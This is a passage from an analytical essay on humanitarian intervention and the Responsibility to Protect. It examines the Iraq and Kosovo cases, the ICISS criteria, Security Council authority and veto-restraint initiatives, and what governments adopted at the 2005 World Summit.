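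Past atrocities can still be evidence of what a government will do next. Roth accepted force to prevent a future slaughter, but only with evidence that it was being prepared and was about to begin, and he found that no one had seriously claimed this before the war. Some people feared that Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons, perhaps even against Iraqis, but as a response to an invasion, so this could not be a reason to invade. The commission's wording leads to the same result, since it requires harm that is occurring or "imminently likely".

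The historian Juan Cole disagreed in part. In *Humanitarian Grounds for Iraq War?*, Cole (2004) argued that Saddam's treatment of the Marsh Arabs of southern Iraq from the mid-1990s could qualify as genocide, and that it was recent and ongoing. If correct, this would bear directly on just cause, but Cole gave no figures for killings close to 2003. He also pointed out that most legal systems have no time limit for prosecuting murder and saw no reason to have one for genocide. This supports a trial more than a war, because a time limit governs when the state may punish. Cole still thought the Bush administration should have asked the Security Council to act under the Genocide Convention, and that by invading without the Council it had behaved like a vigilante.

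### Iraq and the precautionary tests

For Roth, the lack of ongoing or imminent mass slaughter was enough to settle the matter. He went through the remaining tests anyway.

**Last resort.** Roth argued that governments should have tried to prosecute Saddam before invading Iraq. Indictments had helped to undermine Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia and Charles Taylor in Liberia before either was arrested. Roth did not claim that an indictment would certainly have worked in Iraq. He would have accepted skipping it if a mass slaughter had been under way, so how much a government must try first depends on how fast people are dying.

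Roth was inconsistent about which court could have acted. In the 2005 debate *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, published by the Carnegie Council, he called the International Criminal Court the obvious mechanism. But he had explained in his own essay that the court could not try crimes committed before July 2002, which excluded most of Saddam's. A prosecution would have needed a new tribunal like those for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. That option was slower and less certain than he suggested in the debate, but the coalition faced no urgent massacre that would have justified passing it over.

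**Right intention.** The coalition's leaders mentioned Saddam's cruelty before the war, but they gave more weight to weapons and alleged links with terrorists. To identify the main purpose, Roth imagined in the Carnegie Council debate that Iraqi generals had overthrown Saddam just before the invasion and promised to be just as repressive but to let weapons inspectors go wherever they liked. He was certain that the invasion would not have gone ahead. If he was right, protecting Iraqis was not its primary purpose.

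Roth also argued that a state's purpose in going to war affects how it fights and what it does afterwards. General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, had predicted that Iraq would require several hundred thousand troops. The Pentagon's civilian leaders sent about 150,000, few of whom had training in policing. Looters emptied arms depots, and the American administrator, Paul Bremer, then disbanded Iraq's army and police. Roth thought a government mainly concerned with protecting Iraqis would have prepared better for the disorder. But poor planning alone is weak evidence of intention, since a government with humanitarian aims can also be overconfident.

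**Proportional means.** Roth judged proportionality by whether the invading forces complied with humanitarian law. He found that they took extraordinary care when attacking preselected fixed targets, but far less when striking at Iraqi leaders. American forces located the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres, and then bombed a building in that area. All fifty strikes missed their targets, and they killed many civilians. The US Army also fired cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, into populated places. Roth estimated in 2005 that these had killed about 1,000 people.

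The commission's version also requires that the operation be no larger than protection demands. In 2003 the coalition invaded the whole country and replaced its political system. In 1991, when Kurds fleeing Saddam's forces were dying of cold on the Turkish border, Human Rights Watch supported a no-fly zone over northern Iraq so that they could go home safely. That operation had a threatened population and a limited goal, so observers could judge whether it used more force than necessary. There was no imminent massacre in 2003 to measure the invasion against, so it is very hard to show that an operation of that size was the minimum necessary.

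Reasonable prospects was the one test that Roth thought the war had probably met. In his view, it was reasonable just before the invasion to believe that Iraqis would be better off without Saddam, although sending too few troops made this less likely. He set a stricter standard than ICISS, requiring that force be reasonably likely to do more good than harm. ICISS required only that it not be likely to do worse than inaction. If the evidence were evenly balanced, an intervention could meet the ICISS standard but fail Roth's.

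By the time of the Carnegie Council debate, Roth was less sure. He calculated that Saddam's government had killed about 10,000 people a year on average, and that the war had caused about 25,000 deaths in two and a half years, the same rate. The comparison is biased in the war's favor in one respect, because the average for Saddam's rule includes the peaks of 1988 and 1991, while the relevant alternative was Iraq after March 2003 under a government whose killing had already declined. The actual death toll also cannot settle whether the war met the test, because the commission asked what was likely at the time of the decision.

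### A defence of the war

Fernando Tesón, a legal philosopher at Florida State University, made the fullest case for the invasion of Iraq as a humanitarian intervention. In *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, Tesón (2005) argued that critics had confused intention with motive. Following John Stuart Mill, he defined an intention as what a person commits to doing, and a motive as the further goal they hope to achieve by it. Someone who saves a drowning woman because she owes him money still intends to rescue her, and the rescue is a good act even if we think less of him. Similarly, India carried out a humanitarian intervention when it stopped the massacres in Bangladesh in 1971, even if its motive was to dominate the region.

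On Tesón's view, the coalition intended to free Iraqis from Saddam, and its concern about weapons was only a motive. He held that the war would not have been humanitarian if the coalition had installed an equally vicious but friendly ruler. He thought the coalition showed its intention to liberate by deciding to stay, organize elections and support a liberal constitution. He also cited evidence that most Iraqis welcomed Saddam's fall, which ICISS would have accepted as relevant to right intention.

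Tesón's distinction is a good answer to anyone who demands pure motives, but neither Roth nor ICISS demanded them. ICISS asked that the primary purpose be to halt or avert suffering, "whatever other motives intervening states may have". India's intervention could pass that test because there was an ongoing slaughter to stop. In Iraq, Tesón described the removal of a regime as the humanitarian act, but ICISS had specifically excluded that as an aim in itself. His defence of the coalition's intention therefore depends on his view that ending tyranny is a just cause.

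He set that threshold at "severe tyranny", which includes pervasive and serious oppression as well as past or present atrocities. He mainly objected that Roth's threshold would shield a government from intervention if it finished a genocide quickly, because nobody would be left to save. Under such a rule, he argued, Hitler could have avoided removal on humanitarian grounds by killing every Jew within his reach.

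Roth replied in the Carnegie Council debate that speeding up a massacre makes intervention easier to justify while it is happening. That is true, but it is little help when killers can finish before troops arrive. The commission's permission to act before a massacre begins is a better answer, provided that states have clear evidence in time. Without it, Tesón is right that the perpetrators avoid a humanitarian war. They can still be punished, however, and invading their country afterwards would put more civilians at risk without saving the original victims.

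The objection is stronger for ethnic cleansing. Tesón used the example of Kosovo, where Serbian forces accelerated their expulsions after NATO began bombing in 1999. People who have been driven out are still alive, and an intervention could help them return home. The commission allowed force to "halt or avert" ethnic cleansing but did not explain whether that includes reversing a completed expulsion.

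Severe tyranny is also harder to define than mass killing. Roth warned that a lower threshold would make it easier to justify wars like the one the United States sponsored against Nicaragua's Sandinista government in the 1980s. Tesón answered that the Sandinistas were ordinary authoritarians and that American actions against them were disproportionate. But the Reagan administration had called them tyrants, and under Tesón's rule governments would have to argue about when tyranny becomes severe.

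Tesón conceded that the war's success mattered. He wrote that history would judge the effort less kindly if the coalition failed to liberate Iraq, even though nobody could know the outcome beforehand. A pre-agreed test for deciding whether to invade therefore has to rely on forecasts.

He and the commission also disagreed about whether an intervention had to pass every test to be justified. ICISS said it did. Tesón treated his own principles as considerations to weigh against the urgency of ending tyranny, so failing one counted against a war but did not necessarily make it wrong. His approach gives governments more freedom in unusual cases, but it also means that two governments could agree on every fact about Iraq, and on which principles the war had violated, and still disagree about whether it was justified.

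## Right authority: who may decide, and what follows if the Security Council does not

Roth and Tesón reached opposite verdicts on Iraq, and governments can disagree in the same way. States that accept a list of tests therefore also have to agree on who applies it. ICISS gave that role to the UN Security Council and had "absolutely no doubt" that no better body existed. It then had to explain what should happen if the Council refused to act or took too long.

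During its consultations, the commission heard many complaints that large countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have no permanent seat on the Council and that the Council is not accountable to the General Assembly. The commission chose the Council anyway, because almost everyone it consulted wanted the Council at the centre of any agreement. It also believed that approval by a representative body makes an intervention legitimate, while states tend to see an intervention by one country as self-interested.

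### The order of resort

The 2001 report describes a sequence that begins with the Council:

1. The states that want to intervene formally ask the Council for authorization. The Council can also take up the matter itself, or the Secretary-General can raise it under Article 99 of the Charter.
2. The Council deals with the request promptly and seeks adequate verification of the facts on the ground.
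3. If the Council rejects the proposal or does not deal with it "in a reasonable time", the General Assembly can consider it in an emergency special session under the "Uniting for Peace" procedure.
4. A regional or sub-regional organization can act within its own area, provided that it then seeks the Council's authorization.
5. If nobody authorizes action, "concerned states" may turn to other means. ICISS presented this as a warning to the Council.

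The commission listed the Assembly and regional organizations as alternatives and did not require states to try the Assembly first. It also did not define "promptly" or "a reasonable time". Alicia Bannon (2006) pointed out in *The Responsibility To Protect*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, that the Council did not take direct action against the perpetrators in Darfur until March 2005, two years after the violence began. The Council discussed Darfur for much of that time, so a government could have argued either that the Council was dealing with the matter or that it had already failed.

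### The General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in November 1950, after the Soviet Union began blocking Council action on the Korean War. Nine members of the Council or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session, and no permanent member can veto the call. The Assembly must meet within 24 hours of the request and goes straight to a debate among all members. It can recommend action by a two-thirds majority, but it cannot order any state to comply.

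ICISS thought that an overwhelming General Assembly vote would give an intervention a high degree of legitimacy and might persuade the Council to reconsider. It did not claim that the vote would make the intervention lawful. It doubted that sponsors who lacked a Council majority or faced a veto would often persuade two-thirds of all UN members, though it thought Kosovo and Rwanda "might just conceivably" have been exceptions. It still valued the procedure because the possibility of a special session puts pressure on the Council.

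The three operations the commission cited as precedents are weak support for using force against an unwilling government. The Council itself recommended military help for South Korea in June 1950, months before the procedure existed. Egypt consented to the peacekeepers the Assembly sent in 1956. In 1960, the Council had already sent troops to the Congo at its government's request when the Assembly took up the matter.

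Another difficulty is that the 1950 resolution mentions recommending armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. When the Council acts on a massacre inside one country, it usually calls the situation a *threat* to the peace, for which the resolution mentions collective measures but not armed force. Supporters of a wider role for the Assembly can rely instead on Articles 10 and 11 of the Charter, which let it make recommendations on peace and security generally. But a recommendation under those articles does not clearly lift the Charter's ban on force.

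### Regional organizations

Neighbouring states usually know the parties to a conflict better than distant ones, and they have more reason to see it resolved, since refugees and rebels cross their borders. But ICISS observed that region-wide organizations have been reluctant to intervene in their own member states. Governments fear that they might be the next target, and smaller states distrust the region's strongest state.

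The Charter requires the Council's authorization in advance, but ICISS saw some room for later approval because the Council had approved West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone after they began. Later approval could save lives when the Council is slow. But an organization that relies on it sends troops to fight before knowing whether the Council will approve, and a permanent member can still veto approval.

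African governments have dealt with part of this problem by treaty. The African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000, gives the organization a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity if its assembly of heads of state decides to. Each member has therefore accepted the conditions and the deciding body in advance. The treaty does not remove the UN Charter's requirement that the Security Council authorize the intervention.

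### A prediction or a permission

Finally, ICISS warned that if the Council fails to act in "conscience-shocking situations", it is unrealistic to expect concerned states to rule out other means. This is a prediction about what governments will do and does not authorize them to do it. The commission also warned that states acting without UN discipline might intervene for the wrong reasons or ignore the precautionary tests, which is an argument against such interventions.

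The commission said it went no further because it believed states would never reach consensus on proposals that accepted the validity of interventions authorized by neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly. This was a judgement about what governments would agree to, and it left open whether an unauthorized intervention to rescue people could be right. The commission also asked, but did not answer, whether bypassing the Council damages international order more than allowing a slaughter while the Council stands by.

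Bannon read the report as leaving open unilateral action. She quoted its statement that, if the Council rejects a proposal or delays too long, it is difficult to argue that alternative means "can be entirely discounted". But that sentence introduces the report's discussion of the General Assembly and regional organizations, so it is weak evidence for her reading.

A later passage supports her better. ICISS warned that the UN's credibility might suffer lasting damage if a coalition intervened without authorization, respected "all the criteria we have identified" and visibly succeeded. An unauthorized coalition can respect all the criteria, including right authority, if that criterion only requires states to *seek* the Council's authorization, which is what the report literally says. A coalition that asked and was refused would then pass, but right authority would be little more than a duty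 to ask.

The difference between predicting and permitting is clear in law, since no government could cite the report as authorization. It is much less clear as guidance, because a foreign ministry considering an unauthorized intervention could read the same passage as describing the conditions under which the world would probably forgive it.

### Kosovo in 1999

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia two years earlier had shown how such a case might arise. In 1998, as Serbian and Yugoslav forces fought Albanian rebels in Kosovo and drove civilians from their homes, the Security Council adopted several resolutions under Chapter VII, but none authorized force. NATO governments expected Russia and China to veto any resolution that did, so they never put one to a vote. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999.

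Two days later, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that the operation stop. The Council rejected it by twelve votes to three. Defenders of the operation treated the vote as a sign of approval, but five of the twelve votes against the resolution came from NATO members, and the Council's refusal to condemn the operation did not authorize it.

NATO's intervention in Kosovo did not follow the steps that ICISS later set out. NATO did not formally ask the Security Council for authorization, nor did it turn to the General Assembly. It could not rely on the regional route either, because Yugoslavia was not a NATO member. NATO argued that the conflict could spill over into its territory, which explains its concern but does not put Kosovo within its area.

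Even though a veto was almost certain, a formal request would have forced Russia and China to defend their votes in public and shown whether the proposal had majority support. It would also have been risky for NATO, because bombing after an explicit refusal would have looked more like defiance of the Council.

Three of the governments that bypassed the Council, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, had vetoes of their own. ICISS argued that states which insist on keeping their veto have a weaker case for ignoring another permanent member's veto. The argument applies to Kosovo even though no vote took place, since NATO did not seek one because it expected a veto.

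Most NATO governments said little about the law, and ICISS described their legal justification as "asserted but largely unargued". Belgium said more when Yugoslavia sued it at the International Court of Justice. Among other arguments, it invoked necessity, claiming that the bombing was needed to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. This defence allows a state to break a rule if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

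Necessity does not excuse the violation of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. Many lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm. Belgium argued that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia protected other norms of the same rank, including the right to life. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2004 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the argument was sound.

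### "Illegal but legitimate"

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden's prime minister had initiated, published its findings in 2000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the commission concluded that NATO's intervention was illegal because it lacked the Security Council's prior approval, but legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted. The commission also wrote that the case taught "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" and did not open a new era of humanitarian intervention.

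The advantage of this verdict over the defence of necessity is that it leaves the ban on force intact, so a government that wants to imitate NATO still has to admit it would be breaking the law. The disadvantage is that states receive two answers to whether they may act. If other governments regularly excuse a breach, nobody can predict from the legal rule what will happen to a state that commits one. The Kosovo commission saw this problem and called for urgent clarification of the legal grounds for using force to defend human rights.

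The Kosovo commission's reason for calling the intervention legitimate, that diplomacy had been exhausted, is also disputed. Critics argued that no government in Belgrade could have accepted the agreement proposed at the failed peace talks in Rambouillet, France, because it gave NATO forces free movement throughout Yugoslavia. The operation's defenders replied that Milošević had broken earlier commitments and that his forces were preparing an offensive. Even if diplomacy had been exhausted, that would satisfy only the test of last resort. NATO's tactics raised questions about proportional means, and the commission itself called for better tactics and rules of engagement. Expulsions also accelerated after the bombing began, which raised questions about reasonable prospects.

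### Whether the other tests can make up for missing authority

ICISS noted that the states that bombed Yugoslavia used the threshold and precautionary tests to defend their action. Their defence relies on a more general argument that an intervention can be justified without Security Council authorisation if it meets all the other tests. That argument depends on four premises, each open to challenge.

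Bannon argued that sovereignty does not include a right to commit or permit atrocities, so outside force that stops them does not violate it. This is a persuasive answer to the government concerned, but the ban on force also protects that country's civilians, who may die in the intervention, and other states that want to avoid a wider war. Bannon accepted that her argument removes the sovereignty objection but does not by itself make unilateral action legal.

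The Charter's ban on force still applies when the Security Council declines to act, so the power to use force does not pass to individual states. In 2005 governments accepted a responsibility to protect through the UN. Bannon inferred that inaction is now a breach of duty, and that states responding to it act in a "legal void". But governments also agreed in 2005 to act "on a case-by-case basis", which is hard to read as a duty to intervene every time. A refusal is also not always a failure, because members might vote against an intervention that they think would start a larger war. They would then have applied the test of reasonable prospects and reached a different answer from those who favour intervening.

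Authorization has purposes beyond checking whether the other tests are met. It settles who decides when honest governments disagree, gives powerful states a chance to object before troops move, and stops one group of states from claiming a power that it would deny to others. A coalition that acts alone gives up these benefits, even if it has plainly met the other tests. Aquinas likewise held that a good cause did not make up for the lack of a ruler's authority.

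The record gives little reason for confidence that states wanting to intervene can judge whether they have met the tests. The tests require forecasts, comparisons with measures nobody has tried, and an honest account of one's own purposes. A government that has already decided on war is badly placed to provide these. Supporters of unilateral action can answer that the Security Council's permanent members are no more impartial, since one may veto a rescue to protect an ally. That is a reason to reform the Council, but it does not make the intervening states impartial.

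Bannon did not think that meeting the tests was enough. She wanted states to try every option available through the UN, including the General Assembly, before acting alone. She opposed unilateral American military intervention in Darfur in 2006, even though the killing continued, because the United States had not exhausted those options.

The argument is strongest for a case like Rwanda, with a massacre in full view, a small force that could save many people, and no time for another vote. Even there, it supports excusing the rescuers more than it supports a general rule that states may authorize their own use of force. A general rule would also apply to governments that wrongly claimed to see another Rwanda.

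### Restraining the veto

Another approach is to make the Council less likely to fail. ICISS thought it was unrealistic to amend the Charter's veto rules, so it supported an idea suggested to it by a senior representative of one permanent member. The five permanent members would agree not to veto a resolution on a humanitarian crisis that otherwise had majority support, unless their vital national interests were involved.

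The exception is wide because, in the body of the report, it covers any case in which a permanent member *claims* that its vital interests are involved, and the commission named nobody to check the claim. Over Kosovo, Russia could have cited its ties to Serbia and NATO's expansion towards its borders. The code would have been most useful when a permanent member with little at stake used its veto to bargain over something else, which the commission said had happened too often.

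Governments considered a similar commitment in 2005 but dropped it from the summit text, largely under American pressure, according to Bannon. *Британія підтримала ініціативу про обмеження права вето в Раді Безпеки ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that France revived the idea in 2013. In 2015, France and Mexico presented a political declaration calling on permanent members to voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes.

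Eleven African countries joined the declaration in May 2026, bringing the total to 118 (Taştan Sevinç, 2026, *11 African countries join France-Mexico's push to limit UN veto*). In September the United Kingdom became the second permanent member to join, after France, which brought the total to 128, one short of two-thirds of UN members (Gulf News, *UK joins call for limiting UN Security Council vetoes*). Reaching two-thirds would not make the commitment binding, but its backers hope to make vetoes politically harder to cast.

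The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, a coalition of small and medium-sized states, wrote a separate code of conduct in 2015. Its supporters pledge "not to vote against a credible draft resolution" on timely and decisive action to end or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes (Nuhanovic Foundation, *2015 code of conduct regarding security council action against genocide*). ACT's *Explanatory Note on the Code of Conduct* (2015) explains that the code applies to any state that sits on the Council, now or in future, because action needs the support of elected as well as permanent members.

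The code had 107 supporting states in December 2015, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 December 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Liechtenstein* (2015). ACT (2024) lists 130 as of 8 January 2024. The Tamil Guardian reported that France and the United Kingdom signed the code at its launch, but that China, Russia and the United States did not.

A state that supports the code can still help block a resolution. It can say the draft is not credible, since the pledge leaves that judgement to each state, or it can abstain. If eight members vote for a resolution and seven abstain, the resolution falls one vote short of the nine it needs, even though no one voted against it.

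General Assembly resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote in April 2022, requires the Assembly to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The debate must take place within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The resolution does not call on any state to give up its veto. It applies to vetoes on every subject, including Russia's veto on 30 October 2026 of a draft on Western Sahara, which did not concern mass atrocities (Newsroom America, *UK Condemns Russia's Veto of UN Western Sahara Resolution*, 2026). A permanent member that casts a veto has to expect public criticism, but the veto still stands after the debate.

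There appears to be no documented case of a permanent member withholding a veto because of any of these measures. Such a case would be hard to detect because governments seldom explain why they did not use a veto, and sponsors often abandon a draft when they expect one. But the pattern of support gives little reason to think it has happened. The United Kingdom has not cast a veto since 1989, as its embassy in Mexico noted in Infobae's *Reino Unido se une a la resolución francomexicana para limitar el veto* (2026), and neither has France. Both had stopped using the veto long before they promised to limit it. The three permanent members that still use it have joined neither the declaration nor the code. In the year to June 2025, the United States cast vetoes over the Middle East and Russia over Sudan, according to Global Issues' *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025).

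## What governments accepted in 2005 and what they left out

ICISS could only recommend its six tests and its code on the veto. Governments had their first real chance to adopt them at the UN World Summit in New York in September 2005. By then a UN panel had rewritten the tests, and Kofi Annan had separated them from R2P.

### The Panel's five criteria and Annan's request

In 2003, after the Security Council had split over Iraq, Annan appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change to review how the UN deals with dangers to peace. Its 16 members included Gareth Evans and former senior officials from all five permanent members of the Council. In its report, *A More Secure World* (2004), the Panel endorsed R2P and proposed five criteria for the Council to consider whenever it decides whether to authorize force:

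- Seriousness of threat: the threatened harm must be clear and serious enough to justify force at first sight. If the threat is internal to a state, it must involve genocide or other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing or serious violations of international humanitarian law.
- Proper purpose, which corresponds to right intention.
- Last resort.
- Proportional means.
- Balance of consequences, which corresponds to reasonable prospects.

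The Panel's last four criteria closely follow ICISS's precautionary tests, but they refer to the threat rather than to human suffering. The first criterion is broader than just cause, because the Panel wanted to cover all force that the Council might authorize, including force against a state that threatens other states. For harm inside a state, the first criterion is stricter than ICISS's test. It requires the harm to be actual or "imminently apprehended", which removes the doubt about whether a merely feared massacre could qualify, and it leaves out natural catastrophes. The Panel had no separate test of right authority because it addressed its criteria to the Council, which already had that authority.

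The Panel asked both the Council and the General Assembly to adopt the criteria in declaratory resolutions. It hoped the criteria would make agreement in the Council more likely and give states less reason to bypass it, though it did not expect them to settle every case.

Annan took up the proposal in *In Larger Freedom*, his report of March 2005. He asked the Council to adopt a resolution setting out the principles and stating that it intended to be guided by them. In summarizing the last criterion, he mentioned only a reasonable chance of success and omitted the comparison with inaction. An operation that achieved its aim while doing terrible harm could therefore have met the criterion.

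Annan put R2P and the criteria in different parts of his report, with R2P under the rule of law and the criteria under the use of force. Bellamy (2008), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Problem of Military Intervention*, explains that Annan wanted to show that R2P was about more than force, and to protect it from the almost inevitable rejection of the criteria. Separating them made it easy for governments to accept R2P and discard the criteria.

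### Opposite objections

The United States opposed criteria because they might restrict it. According to Bellamy, American officials rejected the ICISS criteria outright at the Council's annual retreat in May 2002, arguing that permanent members should not limit their right to cast a veto whenever they saw fit. By 2005 the United States was concerned about its freedom of action more generally. Russia and China feared that the United States and its allies might use criteria to get around the Council. India shared this worry, as did other governments, particularly in Asia, though few of them said so publicly.

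The American argument of 2002 applies better to ICISS's veto code than to its tests, because a permanent member could accept every test and still keep an unlimited veto. But a government that had endorsed the tests would find some vetoes harder to explain, and other states could use the tests to judge its own wars.

The Russian and Chinese objection also went beyond the Panel's proposal, which concerned only Council decisions, but it had a basis in recent events. In April 1999, during the bombing of Yugoslavia, the British prime minister Tony Blair proposed five tests for intervention, which he thought could show when coalitions might legitimately act without the Council. Once a list of conditions exists, a coalition can cite it even if its drafters did not intend that.

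The invasion of Iraq hardened these attitudes. In July 2003 a forum of social democratic governments rejected a British proposal to endorse criteria, because they feared others would use the criteria to justify the war. Britain itself doubted, as did France, that agreed criteria would produce the political will to act. Even Canada, which had created ICISS, recognized that a full campaign for criteria in the General Assembly could "backfire terribly" and destroy support for R2P.

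Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, distrusted R2P with or without criteria because they saw it as a more sophisticated way to justify humanitarian intervention. In April 2005 India's ambassador, Nirupam Sen, warned the General Assembly against using discussions of R2P to legitimize a "right of humanitarian intervention" or "military humanism". Luck (2008) reports in *The United Nations and the Responsibility to Protect* that governments which feared giving the major military powers a licence to intervene insisted on limiting R2P to four listed crimes. These governments therefore had more effect on which harms R2P covers than on the tests for using force.

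Several African governments supported criteria to make the Council more transparent and accountable to other UN members. In March 2005 the African Union endorsed the Panel's list in its common position on UN reform, the Ezulwini Consensus. At South Africa's insistence, the Union added that the guidelines "should not undermine the responsibility of the international community to protect". This addressed the danger that governments might cite an unmet criterion as an excuse to do nothing.

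To keep the United States, China, Russia and India on board, negotiators first reduced the proposal to a promise to go on discussing criteria, then gave up that promise too. Bellamy cites a 2007 memo in which Allan Rock, Canada's ambassador to the UN during the negotiations, told him that the diplomats promoting R2P had concluded that criteria were "a bridge too far" for the Americans and never seriously put them forward. The criteria's supporters therefore dropped them to save the rest of the proposal, without a vote or a full debate.

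The veto code failed as well. Bellamy's earlier article, *Whither the Responsibility to Protect* (2006), reports that India asked the permanent members to commit not to veto R2P measures, and they refused. India's two positions are compatible because coalitions have less excuse to bypass the Council when vetoes do not block it, whereas published criteria might give them more.

### The American letter of August 2005

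R2P was a small part of a long document on development, security, human rights and UN management. Diplomats had been negotiating the document for six months when the United States submitted more than 500 amendments in mid-August, according to the Reuters report *US urges quick negotiations, changes on UN reform* (Leopold, 2005). Usborne (2005) put the number at 750 in *American ambassador seeks to scupper UN's global strategy with 750 amendments*. John Bolton, who had become American ambassador to the UN on 1 August, denied that this was a last-minute ambush. He showed journalists detailed American amendments dating back to 25 June, according to *Bolton Voices Opposition to U.N. Proposals*.

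On 30 August Bolton (2005) wrote to the other ambassadors about the draft paragraph on R2P. He accepted that a state must protect its own people, and that other countries have a responsibility to act when that state allows atrocities. But he called the second responsibility general and moral, and denied that the UN, the Council or individual states had any legal obligation to intervene. He also rejected the argument that the principle of non-intervention prevents the Council from acting.

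Bolton's letter does not mention the Panel's criteria. The closest it comes is the statement that the measures for specific cases "cannot be pre-determined in the abstract". Bolton was objecting to a commitment to act, which the criteria would not have created, but the same reasoning counts against any list of conditions that the Council must consider. The letter is therefore good evidence of the American attitude. It is weaker evidence of why negotiators dropped the criteria, which Rock's memo addresses more directly.

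Other governments partly gave way to the American amendments. In the draft, states "recognize our shared responsibility" to take collective action through the Council. Bolton wanted them to "stand ready" to take it, and in the final text they are "prepared to". He also wanted to replace an "obligation" to use peaceful means with a "moral responsibility". The final text keeps "responsibility" but drops "moral".

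Bolton lost on other points. Governments kept the duty to prevent incitement, which he had wanted to delete because the American constitution protects free speech. They did not add "economic" to the list of peaceful means, and they refused to add "other large-scale atrocities" to the four crimes. Bolton had proposed the latter phrase to avoid legal arguments about whether a particular massacre was genocide, and to make clear that R2P did not cover every war crime. The dispute over whether the killings in Darfur were genocide gave some support to his first reason. His second reason also identified a real gap, since a soldier who murders a single prisoner commits a war crime, and the final text sets no minimum scale.

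Bolton argued that the text should not rule out action without the Security Council's approval. He was thinking of humanitarian catastrophes in which states could also claim self-defence. But his amendments kept the words "through the Security Council", and so did the final text.

Two important phrases, "manifestly failing" and "on a case-by-case basis", appear in neither the draft Bolton was editing nor his amendments, so negotiators must have added them in the last two weeks. The second phrase resembles Bolton's argument that UN action should depend on the circumstances. Bellamy considers the phrase a deliberate attempt to weaken the Council's responsibility.

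Sulyok recounts in *Understanding the Responsibility to Protect* that UN leaders ended the talks just before the summit was due to start by simply removing the brackets that still marked the R2P paragraphs as disputed. More than 150 heads of state and government adopted the whole document on 16 September, according to Kirgis (2005) in *International Law Aspects of the 2005 World Summit Outcome Document*.

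Within three months Algeria and Egypt were arguing that they had agreed only to discuss R2P further. The removal of the brackets gives such complaints some procedural basis. But Luck points out that the negotiations on R2P were long and contentious, so governments could not credibly claim that they had failed to notice the paragraphs. They also adopted the document by consensus, and any government that objected could have said so.

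### The two texts side by side

Paragraphs 138 and 139 of the 2005 World Summit Outcome are the only version of R2P that all UN members have endorsed. They differ from the ICISS report on almost every criterion.

| Subject | ICISS report, 2001 | World Summit Outcome, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including deaths from state collapse or natural catastrophe | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
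| Timing | Harm is occurring or "imminently likely" | No rule on how close the harm must be |
| When other states' responsibility begins | The state is "unwilling or unable" to protect its people, or is the perpetrator | For collective action, national authorities "are manifestly failing" to protect their populations |
| Right intention | The main purpose must be to halt or avert suffering | No test |
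| Last resort | States must have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds for thinking lesser measures would fail | "Should peaceful means be inadequate" |
| Proportional means | The minimum force necessary to protect people | No test |
| Reasonable prospects | A reasonable chance of success, with consequences not likely to be worse than those of inaction | No test |
| Authority | The Security Council first, with the General Assembly and regional organizations as alternatives | "Through the Security Council", cooperating with regional organizations "as appropriate" |
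| Veto | Permanent members should hold back unless their vital interests are involved | No commitment |
| Duty to act | A responsibility to react | "Prepared to" act "on a case-by-case basis" |

Bellamy regards "manifestly failing" as a higher bar than "unwilling or unable". It requires stronger evidence, because the failure must be obvious. But it is easier to apply in one way, because outside governments no longer have to decide whether a regime lacks the will or the means to stop a massacre, since either counts.

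The new wording is less clear about a massacre that has not started. Suppose a government is arming militias and broadcasting calls to kill a minority. Supporters of early action could argue that the government is already failing in its responsibility, which under paragraph 138 includes preventing the four crimes and their incitement. Opponents could reply that nobody has yet committed a crime from which the population needed protection. The ICISS wording would have resolved this dispute by allowing action on clear evidence that killing was likely.

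The remaining version of last resort is also looser than it seems. Paragraph 139 lets states take "collective action" if peaceful means are inadequate, but Sulyok objects that collective action includes asset freezes, travel bans and embargoes, which are coercive but not violent. The phrase therefore distinguishes diplomacy from coercion, but not sanctions from bombing. The Council has to rely on the weak last-resort requirement in Article 42 of the Charter for that second distinction.

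The 2005 text drops three precautionary tests without replacing them, so it does not require the Council to ask what an intervention is for, whether it is larger than necessary, or whether it is likely to work. Council members can still ask these questions. Because they decide "case by case", they are free to reject an operation that would start a wider war, and just as free to refuse one for reasons unrelated to the people at risk.

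Governments did make the harm criterion somewhat more precise by naming four crimes. Bellamy points out that treaties and court rulings give all four fairly precise legal meanings. For example, crimes against humanity must be widespread or systematic and must follow from the policy of a state or organization. The phrase "large scale" has no comparable definition. Bellamy's claim is weakest for ethnic cleansing, which is not a separate crime in international law and which Sulyok calls exceedingly hard to define. He doubts that omitting it would have changed much, because acts of ethnic cleansing usually amount to one of the other three crimes.

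### What kind of commitment it is

The World Summit Outcome is General Assembly resolution 60/1, not a treaty, and Assembly resolutions cannot create binding obligations on the use of force. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* describes the Outcome's two paragraphs on the subject as a "political commitment" that rests on existing legal duties.

Of the 2005 commitments, a state's duty to protect its own population has the firmest legal basis, because treaties and customary law already require states to prevent and punish genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The duty of other states to respond has a much weaker basis. Luck cites the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. They call on states to cooperate by lawful means to end the gravest breaches, but the Commission considered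 it "open to question" whether such a duty yet existed. Luck concludes that the promise of a timely response creates no new legal obligation.

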